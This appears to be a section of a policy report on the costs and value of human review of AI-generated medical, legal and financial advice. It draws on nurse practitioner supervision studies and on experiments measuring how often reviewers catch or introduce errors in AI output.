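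OpenAI also has people review conversations in which a user seems to be planning serious violence. If the reviewers see an imminent threat to someone else, they can contact the police. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI detected the messages, reviewed them and alerted the FBI. Police arrested the man, who later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

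OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown. The reviewers' workload and catch rate cannot be calculated without the number of conversations that software flagged and people read. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Anthropic referred two conversations with its chatbot Claude to the police within six weeks but has not published its threshold for referral, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

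The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found alerts to families can also fail. Because the chatbot answers immediately, a slow review can only limit further harm. OpenAI is therefore adding automatic measures, such as more cautious answers when recent chats contain warning signs of violence.

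A larger team would not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week has a conversation that a person should read, and that software finds all of these but also flags four harmless conversations for each one. Reviewers would read 1.5 million conversations a week. At three minutes each, this would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers, compared with the 429,000 needed to check one case for every user. They would cost $78 million a year at a moderator's $20 an hour, or $470 million at a family doctor's $120.

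This kind of review has a different purpose from sign-off, however. The reviewer decides whether the user is dangerous or in danger, and may never consider whether the chatbot's advice was correct. If ChatGPT recommends the wrong dose of a medicine in a calm conversation, a filter for violence or suicide would not detect it. OpenAI also has people read chats to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reveals this programme from leaked documents. This is closer to an audit of the advice, but it comes too late for the user who received it. It also reduces users' privacy, since the chats can include sensitive personal information.

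### Why advice needs different thresholds

If moderators checked all of TikTok's automated removals at 20 cents each and 2.4% of the removals were wrong, each mistake they found would cost at least $8. Few platforms would pay that to restore an ordinary video when they can wait for its owner to complain. If a chatbot's medical answers were wrong equally often, having a doctor check each answer for $6 would cost at least $250 per mistake found. That would be well worth paying to prevent a wrong diagnosis, but not to correct a harmless error about vitamins.

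Advice takes longer to check than a post. A moderator usually has the whole post and a written rule, while a doctor or lawyer reviewing advice may have to notice what it leaves out. Doctors and lawyers also need a licence, so a company can't double their number within a few months by hiring a contractor in another country.

Appeals would be the hardest part of moderation to copy. People whose posts are removed usually notice and have a reason to complain, which gives the platform free information about its errors. Someone who receives bad advice about a pension may not find out for twenty years. A service that gives pension advice would have to pay people to audit a random sample of its answers for mistakes.

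## Natural experiments with supervision rules for nurse practitioners

Some American states have already removed a requirement for human review, though of work done by nurse practitioners rather than AI. These are nurses with at least a master's degree who diagnose and treat patients and prescribe drugs. Some states require a doctor to supervise this work, others don't, and many have changed their rules at different times. Economists call this a natural experiment because they can use the changes to estimate how the requirement affects price, access and quality without running a trial.

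Milbank Memorial Fund's *Investing in Primary Care* (2025) lists 28 states and Washington, DC, as letting nurse practitioners practise fully on their own. The dispute over supervision rules is mostly about training. Doctors complete 10,000 to 16,000 clinical hours and nurse practitioners 500 to 720, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours relaxing the rules.

### What supervision involves

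In a restrictive state, a nurse practitioner has to sign a collaboration agreement with a doctor. North Carolina requires the two to meet monthly for the first six months and then every six months, according to Single Aim Health's *Nurse Practitioner Collaborative Agreements in North Carolina*. One doctor can work with at most four nurse practitioners in California and six in South Carolina, according to the staffing company DirectShifts' *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2026). Some states also require the doctor to review a minimum share of the nurse practitioner's charts. Tennessee, for example, has required 20% every 30 days.

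Under a quota of this kind, the doctor reviews a sample of charts, usually after the patients have gone home. If a nurse practitioner sees 300 patients a month, the doctor reads 60 of their charts. If the doctor finds no errors in those 60, the overall error rate is probably below 5%, but that inference holds only if the doctor chose the charts at random and would have noticed a mistake.

Actual supervision is often looser than the rules suggest. Martin and Alexander, in *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, surveyed 8,701 advanced practice nurses, most of them nurse practitioners, in 29 states in 2017. Of those with an agreement, only half spoke to their supervising doctor in person at least once a month, and 57% said the doctor reviewed medical records. The survey came from the national body of nursing regulators, which favours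 independent practice, and doctors might have described the same arrangements differently.

One in five of these nurses said they or their employer paid the doctor a fee. Those who paid it themselves typically paid $500 a month, and a few paid more than $4,000. Fees were more common in rural areas, where patients have the fewest alternatives. DirectShifts puts the usual fee in 2026 at $500 to $900 a month. Even arrangements with minimal chart review and no controlled drugs cost about $400.

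At the $2 a minute that a family doctor earns, reading 60 charts for three minutes each would cost $360 a month, and reading all 300 would cost $1,800. A doctor who charges a nurse $400 and reads almost nothing is therefore charging mainly for the signature the nurse needs to work and the legal risk that comes with it.

### Comparing states before and after

States that relax their rules differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison between them would mislead. Most of the studies use a difference-in-differences comparison instead:

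effect = (change in the state that relaxed its rules) − (change over the same period in a state that did not).

Suppose a child's check-up costs $100 in both states at first. A few years later, it costs $104 in the state that relaxed its rules and $110 in the other. The estimated effect is $4 − $10, or −$6. The method removes fixed differences between the states and any trend they share. It assumes that without the reform, the price would have risen by $10 in both states.

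That assumption fails if a state relaxes its rules because it is already short of doctors and its prices are rising faster. Researchers look for this by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends before the reform. But many states relaxed their rules in small steps over several years, so they have no clear pre-reform period. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* (Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) found 29 jurisdictions with significant changes, of which only seven had one sharp change with stable years before and after it.

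States changed their rules at different times, which causes a separate problem. A standard regression uses states that changed early as part of the comparison group for states that changed late. If the effect of a reform grows over time, outcomes in the early states are still changing because of their own reforms, and this biases the estimate for the late states. Newer methods correct for this bias.

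Researchers also disagree about which states count as independent. The Cato Institute counts 30 and Milbank counts 28. McMichael and Markowitz (2020) proposed a common scheme in *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws*. Insurance records are another source of error. Auerbach, Neprash and colleagues explain in *Frequency Of Indirect Billing To Medicare For Nurse Practitioner And Physician Assistant* that a doctor's office can bill a nurse practitioner's visit under the doctor's name. Medicare pays the doctor's full rate for those visits, but only 85% of it for visits the nurse practitioner bills directly. If nurse practitioners start billing for themselves after a reform, the records will show more nurse practitioner visits at lower prices, even if the same people treat the same patients.

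### Prices and earnings

The best-known price estimate comes from Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*. Using insurance claims, they found that stricter rules raise the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up, by 3% to 16%. They found no evidence that the rules affected quality or safety.

The price effect is $3 to $16 on a $100 visit. A supervision fee of $500 a month, spread over 300 visits, adds only $1.67 per visit, so fees can explain only part of the effect. Weaker competition may explain the rest. Kleiner and colleagues also found that letting nurse practitioners work independently raised their wages and lowered doctors' wages, as we would expect if the rules protect doctors from competitors.

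Later work supports only half of this. *New evidence on the labor market effects of scope of practice laws* (Bhai and Mitchell, 2025) used data from 2010 to 2019 and found that nurse practitioners earned more after the reforms but doctors earned no less, possibly because doctors already had more patients than they could see. The number of nurse practitioners also responded slowly. *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* (Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues, 2022) found that employers advertised more jobs for nurse practitioners and that more became self-employed, but their total employment rose only modestly.

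### Access and health

If the reforms improve access to ordinary care, fewer people should be hospitalised for conditions that a clinic could have controlled. McMichael (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare*, using hospital records from more than 20 states between 2010 and 2019. Admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure fell after nurse practitioners became independent, and those still admitted stayed longer on average, which suggests that the mildest cases had avoided hospital. The effect was largest among people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans.

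Removing supervision may also lower costs. Wallace, Bhai and Hughes (2025), in *The effects of nurse practitioner scope of practice laws on diabetic health*, estimate that independence cut the total health care costs of people with diabetes by about 20% in urban areas. This effect is surprisingly large, given that the supervision was often loose, and it needs replication.

The newest study of access offers weaker evidence than its summary implies. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that independence increases visits to nurse practitioners and reduces non-urgent use of emergency departments. Their survey data covered only three of the seven states with a clean reform. The increase in visits was barely statistically significant, and when they controlled for local conditions, it shrank to about 1%, well within the range of chance. Total emergency visits did not change significantly.

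None of this evidence suggests that dropping supervision does much harm. *Nurse practitioner scope of practice and patient harm* (Markowitz and Smith, 2024) found no increase in malpractice payouts or disciplinary reports against nurse practitioners. Payouts against doctors may have fallen, perhaps because doctors were no longer liable for nurse practitioners' work. But few injured patients win compensation, so most uncaught errors would not show up in payouts.

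The clearest evidence of harm concerns doctors' prescribing. Currie, Li and Schnell (2023), in *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, studied 11 states that let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs independently. Opioid prescriptions per person rose by 7.6%, and more than half of the increase came from general practitioners, although the reforms did not apply to them. Prescriptions that combined opioids with benzodiazepines, a dangerous mixture, rose by 15.7%, and fatal overdoses also rose.

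Currie and colleagues argue that doctors became more lenient to avoid losing patients, because doctors' prescribing rose more where there were more nurse practitioners per doctor and did not rise among specialists who don't compete with them. An earlier study by McMichael found that doctors' opioid prescribing fell, and Currie and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in method. They allowed for a separate trend in each county because nurse practitioners' prescribing was already diverging before the reforms. If they are right about competition, an AI service that prescribes without sign-off could also change how doctors prescribe, and a trial of the AI alone would not detect it.

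### Nurse practitioners and doctors in emergency departments

State reforms change many things at once. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) study the narrower question of what happens to a patient who sees a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor. In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, let its nurse practitioners work without supervision. Chan and Chen analysed 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of its emergency departments over the next three years.

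In the raw figures, nurse practitioners look better. Their patients left after 120 minutes on average, compared with 175 for doctors' patients, and cost $165 less. But departments gave them healthier patients. Chan and Chen got around this by using the duty roster, which managers set months in advance. A patient who happens to arrive on a day with more nurse practitioners on duty is more likely to see one, however ill the patient is. Comparing such days with otherwise similar ones reverses the result:

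| Outcome | Effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|
| Length of stay | 18 minutes longer (11%) |
| Cost of the visit | $66 higher (7%) |
| Requests for a specialist's opinion | 11% more |
| CT scans | 8% more |
| Preventable hospital stays within 30 days | 0.25 percentage points more (20%) |
| Deaths within 30 days | no significant difference |

Chan and Chen value a hospital stay at $19,220, so the additional preventable stays cost about $48 per visit. Adding the $66 brings the total to $114, which would pay for 57 minutes of a family doctor's time. A supervisor who could close the whole gap in ten minutes would be well worth paying. But every nurse practitioner in the study worked unsupervised, so it measures the size of the gap, not how much of it a supervisor would close.

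The gap also depends on how complicated the patient is. With the most complicated quarter of patients, nurse practitioners took 28% longer and spent 12% more, and preventable hospital stays did not rise significantly. With simpler patients they spent little extra, and preventable stays rose. They seem to have taken more care when a case looked difficult. A rule that sent only the complicated patients to a doctor would have missed much of the harm.

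Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as doctors, but the savings on wages did not offset the cost of the difference in care. Chan and Chen estimate that assigning them a quarter of all emergency patients costs the Veterans Health Administration a net $129 million a year, or $29 million if they get the simplest quarter of cases. The estimates are imprecise. Before subtracting the savings on wages, the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million.

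Differences within each profession were much larger than the gap between the two professions. In 38% of random pairings of a nurse practitioner with a doctor, the nurse practitioner's patients cost less, counting later preventable hospital stays. A rule that lets any doctor supervise any nurse practitioner would therefore often put the less efficient of the two in charge.

The American Medical Association, which opposes relaxing the rules, publicized the study in *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. The president of the Emergency Nurses Association objected to the study's methods when it first came out, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. The study's design looks sound, but emergency medicine is harder than most of what nurse practitioners do. The Cato Institute describes a 2020 study of 806,434 primary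 care patients whom the same health service reassigned after their doctor left. Those who got a nurse practitioner had similar costs and outcomes to those who got another doctor, and went to hospital less often.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Researchers at Google used nurse practitioners as a comparison group for a supervised medical AI in the g-AMIE study. The state reforms are a less direct comparison because they mostly removed an occasional meeting and a look at some charts. Their results are a warning about AI rules that name a responsible professional without ensuring that the person reads any of the AI's advice. They are weak evidence about reviewing every answer before it is given, which would cost far more but might catch many more errors.

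Nurse practitioners also have safeguards besides supervision. They can lose their licence, they are personally liable, and they ask for help when unsure, as the additional specialist opinions in the emergency departments suggest. *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* (2025) reports little change in how nurse practitioners treat patients once supervision ends. An AI system has no licence or personal liability. Its developer can train it to refer difficult cases to a person, but somebody has to test whether it recognizes them.

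The largest difference between nurse practitioners and AI is how their errors spread. Suppose that 1,000 nurse practitioners each see 300 patients a month, and that 1% of patients take a certain drug. If one nurse practitioner has the wrong dose in mind, about three patients a month are at risk. If a single AI system advises on all 300,000 patients and has the same dose wrong, about 3,000 are at risk. The average error rate could be the same for both, but the AI's mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone notices the pattern.

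The same uniformity makes an AI system much cheaper to audit. The 352 clean audits in Lijo's example would certify an AI system on one kind of task for all its users, whereas certifying 1,000 nurse practitioners individually would take 352,000. Correcting the AI system would also improve it for every user at once, while retraining one nurse practitioner would not improve the work of the other 999.

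Chart quotas therefore make little sense for AI. Sixty charts a month are barely enough to judge one nurse practitioner. If each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users had one case a week, the same 20% quota would require about 86,000 full-time doctors, at three minutes a review. Reviewing a random sample of 36,000 cases would take about 51 doctors one week, and the sample would be large enough to detect an error rate of one in 10,000. Regulators should set the number of cases to audit according to how much harm an error could do, rather than as a share of the total.

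Access would probably change more with AI than it did with nurse practitioners. Training a nurse takes years, so employment rose only mildly after the reforms, but a company can offer an AI service to a whole state in a day. Both the benefits of dropping a review requirement and the harm from a bad system would arrive much faster.

The findings on fees should also apply to law and finance, because the people who sign off there may compete with the service they approve. A lawyer who must approve an AI system's wills could charge the company a monthly fee, read very few of them, and still have a reason to keep the service expensive. New York's education department warns that state rules prohibit fee-splitting between nurse practitioners and their collaborating doctors. A similar ban would stop a reviewer from taking a share of an AI service's revenue, but it would not make the reviewer read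 the wills.

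## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

A lawyer who reads every will that an AI drafts protects clients only by noticing mistakes and correcting them. The lawyer can also do harm by changing a clause that was right. Review lowers the error rate by

p × d − (1 − p) × s,

where p and d are again the AI's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate, and s is the spoil rate, meaning the share of correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong.

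Correct answers usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low spoil rate matters. In the Illinois clinic, the AI gets 2% of treatment plans wrong and the psychologist catches half of those errors. If the psychologist also spoils one correct plan in 98, the review adds as many errors as it removes. If the AI errs in only 0.5% of plans and the psychologist still catches half, spoiling one correct plan in 398 is enough to cancel the benefit.

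### The g-AMIE study

Google's g-AMIE study is a close laboratory equivalent of requiring a doctor's sign-off on a chatbot's medical advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent screens each message and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with its diagnosis and plan. A doctor reads and edits both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

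Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, an early-career primary care doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same rules. Twenty experienced doctors then reviewed the notes and drafts without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Another 19 doctors rated the material before and after the reviewers' edits.

The reviewing doctors sent the AI's message, edited or not, in 93.3% of scenarios. The final leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases that began with the AI, compared with 53.3% of those that began with a doctor and 63.3% of those that began with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant.

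The doctors' edits contributed little to this result. They improved the AI's diagnoses in four scenarios (6.7%) and worsened them in 13 (21.7%). Editing helped more often when a person had done the interview, improving the diagnoses in 20% of the early-career doctors' scenarios, perhaps because their notes had more room for improvement.

The doctors consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, and they improved its follow-up advice. But they tended to weaken its choice of tests, and many edits only shortened its long notes. The raters judged the doctors' edits to the patient message inappropriate in 43.3% of scenarios.

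Reviewing a case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation, so one doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the consultation times come from an earlier study of AMIE rather than from a randomized group in this one.

The study has other limits. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well out of date, and the scenarios were fictional. The workflow was new to the doctors, who had no training in it and could not contact the patient directly. They may also have disagreed with the raters about what a good note looks like, in which case some of the 13 "worse" diagnoses were a matter of opinion. A newer model would probably leave doctors less to improve, but practice might make them better at improving its output.

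*A large language model for complex cardiology care* is more favourable to review. It studied a version of AMIE for heart disease, and general cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up content in 6.5% of the AI's responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists usually spot such content and that combining them with the AI leads to fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure excludes any made-up content that the cardiologists missed.

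### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by giving reviewers AI advice that contains known errors. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to handle 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct each error adequately, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

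If reviewers at the Illinois clinic caught 30% of the AI's errors instead of 50%, their review would prevent €6 of harm per plan, less than the €10 it costs.

Radiologists can be just as vulnerable to AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

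Training in AI use does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors had an average reasoning score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If they did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they got only about 62% of the altered ones right. This figure overstates how many errors they caught, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

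*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to calculate both the catch rate and the spoil rate. In the experiment, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, a system built on the model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

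But the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors (a catch rate of 34%) and replaced 67 of its 644 correct answers with wrong ones (a spoil rate of 10%). In 44 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the doctor's own first answer was also wrong, and the doctors corrected none of these. The share of errors a reviewer can find at all, h in Lijo's checking model, was therefore about half here.

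The table compares these results with those of Zhou and colleagues' 2018 study of speech-recognition notes, described in *For the record*. Professional transcriptionists checked the notes before doctors signed them, which reduced the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%.

| What the reviewers checked | Share that was wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | 22% | 25–35% |
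| Suggested mammogram ratings | 30% | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Answers to dermatology questions | 12.5% | 34% |
| Diagnoses by GPT-4o | 50% | at most about 62% |
| Notes from speech recognition | 64% | 88% |

The people who checked the notes probably did so well because they could compare the text with the doctor's dictation. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, since the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. An AI that fails to ask about pregnancy, as in the Dartmouth example, makes this kind of error.

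Some experiments find less automation bias among more experienced reviewers. In a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI dermatology tool, experienced primary care doctors stayed about as accurate when its advice was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students deferred more, and laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when they read a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that trainees further along in their training resisted automation bias much better, though it tested only 20 trainees. A rule that lets a firm's most junior lawyer approve the AI's advice would probably catch fewer errors than these averages suggest.

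### What happens in daily work

Reviewers might behave differently when real patients are involved. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The doctors' notes showed no detectable sign of copying from the AI's assessments. This is encouraging, but these doctors saw every patient themselves, whereas someone who signs off on a chatbot's answers does not.

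*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system who used an AI tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or stopped looking as hard. Patient mortality did not change, which is evidence against a large increase in harmful mistakes, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic errors.

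The same ambiguity affects people who audit completed work. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compares how ten licensed therapists judged mental health notes before and after they could see Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but changes in individual pass rates ranged from −35% to +35%. The biggest shifts came on questions where the auditors agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time. For example, they passed far fewer treatment plans as evidence-based and accepted more records of past trauma.

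This pattern suggests that the auditors' scores moved towards the AI's suggestions. The scores may have become more accurate, because a mention of trauma is easy to overlook in a long note. But the study can't show whether they did, because nobody established the correct answers independently and the researchers did not randomize the auditors. Either way, agreement between an AI and an auditor who has seen its verdict is poor evidence that the AI is right.

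### Why rare errors are harder to spot

In every experiment in the table, at least one in eight AI answers was wrong. A good system makes mistakes much less often, and people are worse at finding things they rarely encounter (the low-prevalence effect).

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained a tool, and 30% when only 1% did. Karla Evans and colleagues found much the same with radiologists in 2013. They slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a laboratory session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

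This happens mostly because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a finding. In Lijo's checking model, it is rational to search for less time when errors are rarer, but the volunteers and radiologists had been told to find every target.

These experiments used images, and reading text might work differently. But if the effect carries over to text, experiments with many planted errors overstate how often reviewers would catch a reliable AI's mistakes. If a better model cut the Illinois clinic's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and the psychologist's catch rate fell from 50% to 35% as a result, the value of the review would drop from €10 a plan to €1.75.

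### Reviewers who ignore good advice

Besides showing automation bias, reviewers also reject correct advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information about the patient's background, both or neither. The background information improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not improve them on average.

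Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own assessment, although both were based on the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give AI advice too little weight.

An example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose that one patient in ten has a disease, and that a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in people who have it. After seeing the shadow, the radiologist should put the chance of disease at 31%. The AI then flags the same shadow, which adds no new information. If the radiologist counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to 64%.

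Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this double counting outweighs the value of the advice. If the person and the AI rely on mostly different information, even an imperfect AI's advice helps the person. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. If they share nearly everything, combining them is never the best choice, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. This result is theoretical, but it fits Agarwal and colleagues' recommendation to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote Agarwal's paper, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since called for clearly separate roles in radiology, according to RSNA (2025).

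The same people can trust AI both too much and too little. When Chanda and colleagues' doctors disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right, the doctors gave up a correct answer 35% of the time and kept a wrong one 36% of the time. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce the first mistake but probably increase the second, so they need a better way to tell which answers are wrong.

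### Human-AI teams compared with the AI alone

Whether a reviewer improves on the AI depends largely on which of the two performs better alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people and AI improved on the people's results when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI beat neither the AI alone nor the best doctors.

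Medical Economics was reporting on a *JAMA* essay whose four authors conclude that human oversight is likely to make such AI systems worse. Two of them have a financial interest in Curai Health, an AI company that one of the two runs. Those interests don't affect the meta-analyses, but the essay's prediction goes further than the data, since most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases.

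A 2024 trial with 50 doctors shows the same pattern. Doctors with access to GPT-4 mostly did not use the better answers it could give them. Their median score on diagnostic cases was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without access, while the AI alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access (reported in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*).

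In OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of answers to health questions, doctors tried to improve answers written by AI models. They were able to improve the answers of September 2024 models, but not those of April 2025 models, including o3 and GPT-4.1.

Newer experiments mostly agree. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), more than 420 people recruited online and the model GPT-5-mini answered questions on science, long documents, facts and deception. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI got about 31% wrong, so even a perfect method of deciding when to trust the people would have corrected at most 29% of its errors. The best automatic method, which chose between the two answers by their stated confidence, was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. Experts would presumably do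 better.

The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Current models are considerably more capable, so an ordinary reviewer is less likely to know more than the AI. However, *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, notes in its summary of earlier trials that a strong model does not guarantee a strong team.

Average scores can also understate a reviewer's value because they count every error equally. A doctor who adds harmless errors to ten sentences about vitamins but prevents one fatal overdose lowers the average quality of the answers, yet is still well worth employing. None of these experiments had enough cases to measure how often reviewers prevent such rare, severe harm.

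### Review designs that raise the catch rate

Reviewers catch more errors when they form their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. In the dermatology study led from Columbia, doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, especially when it came with a fluent explanation.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, seem to contradict this. They randomized 70 doctors to see a customized GPT-4's analysis either before or after working on a case themselves. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. But the AI alone scored 87%, so deferring to it usually helped. Seeing its analysis first may raise the average score while making it harder for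 doctors to notice the AI's errors, which a review requirement is meant to catch.

A reviewer who judges the case first does nearly all the work that the AI was meant to save, as the second reader does in breast screening. This approach therefore suits a small number of high-risk cases better than it suits every answer a chatbot gives.

Showing sources is cheaper, but it can backfire. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one of its citations supported the answer and 65.8% of the time otherwise, so checking the citations was a useful test. But the citations could also mislead doctors who had been right when CORA was wrong. These doctors kept their own answer in 92% of 25 decisions where they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 34.8% of 23 decisions where a citation seemed to support it. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due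 to chance. A legal reviewer would face the same problem when an AI cites a real judgment that it has misread.

An AI's explanation of its reasoning offers even less protection against its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received misleading AI answers often did no better or did worse on their second attempt, and seeing the AI's reasoning did not help. *AI Consilium* reports that Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations of biased AI predictions did not help either.

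Warnings about specific cases work better than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from GPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in half the cases. Some doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. The lights marked which cases needed a closer look, which a general warning about AI can't do.

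Reviewers need enough time too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and a doctor with 30 seconds per case can verify little. But time alone is not enough. The trial in Pakistan allowed 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and the planted errors still did considerable damage.

Knowledge that the AI lacks helps reviewers most. Background information improved the radiologists' diagnoses, whereas AI predictions did not. A financial adviser who knows that a client is about to divorce can catch a mistake that the file alone wouldn't reveal. Without such knowledge, the adviser has to interpret the file better than the AI did. Review therefore works best when the reviewer can question the client. Doctors in the g-AMIE study complained that they could not easily question patients.

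A company can also test its reviewers by planting errors in the AI advice, provided that it removes them before the advice reaches the client. Airport security systems do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into scans of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and records how many they miss. If one answer in 50 had a planted error, a reviewer who checked 100 answers a day would face about 40 tests in 20 working days, and the company could measure the catch rate instead of assuming it.

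## Studies of selective review and sampling audits

Reviewers miss many errors and make some correct answers wrong, so it makes sense to send them only the cases where they are likely to help. Under selective review, a program scores each case by how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, or both. Cases above a threshold go to a person, and the service releases the rest immediately. It then audits a random sample of the released cases and lowers the threshold if the sample contains too many errors.

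A case is worth reviewing if the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the share of errors that review catches and the harm an error would do, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $6 and catches 60% of errors. If an error would do $1,000 of harm, a person should review the case when the chance of an error is above 1%. The threshold rises to 20% for a $50 inconvenience and falls to 0.01% for $100,000 of harm. A person should therefore review a question about a drug overdose almost regardless of the AI's confidence.

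### An illustrative comparison of designs

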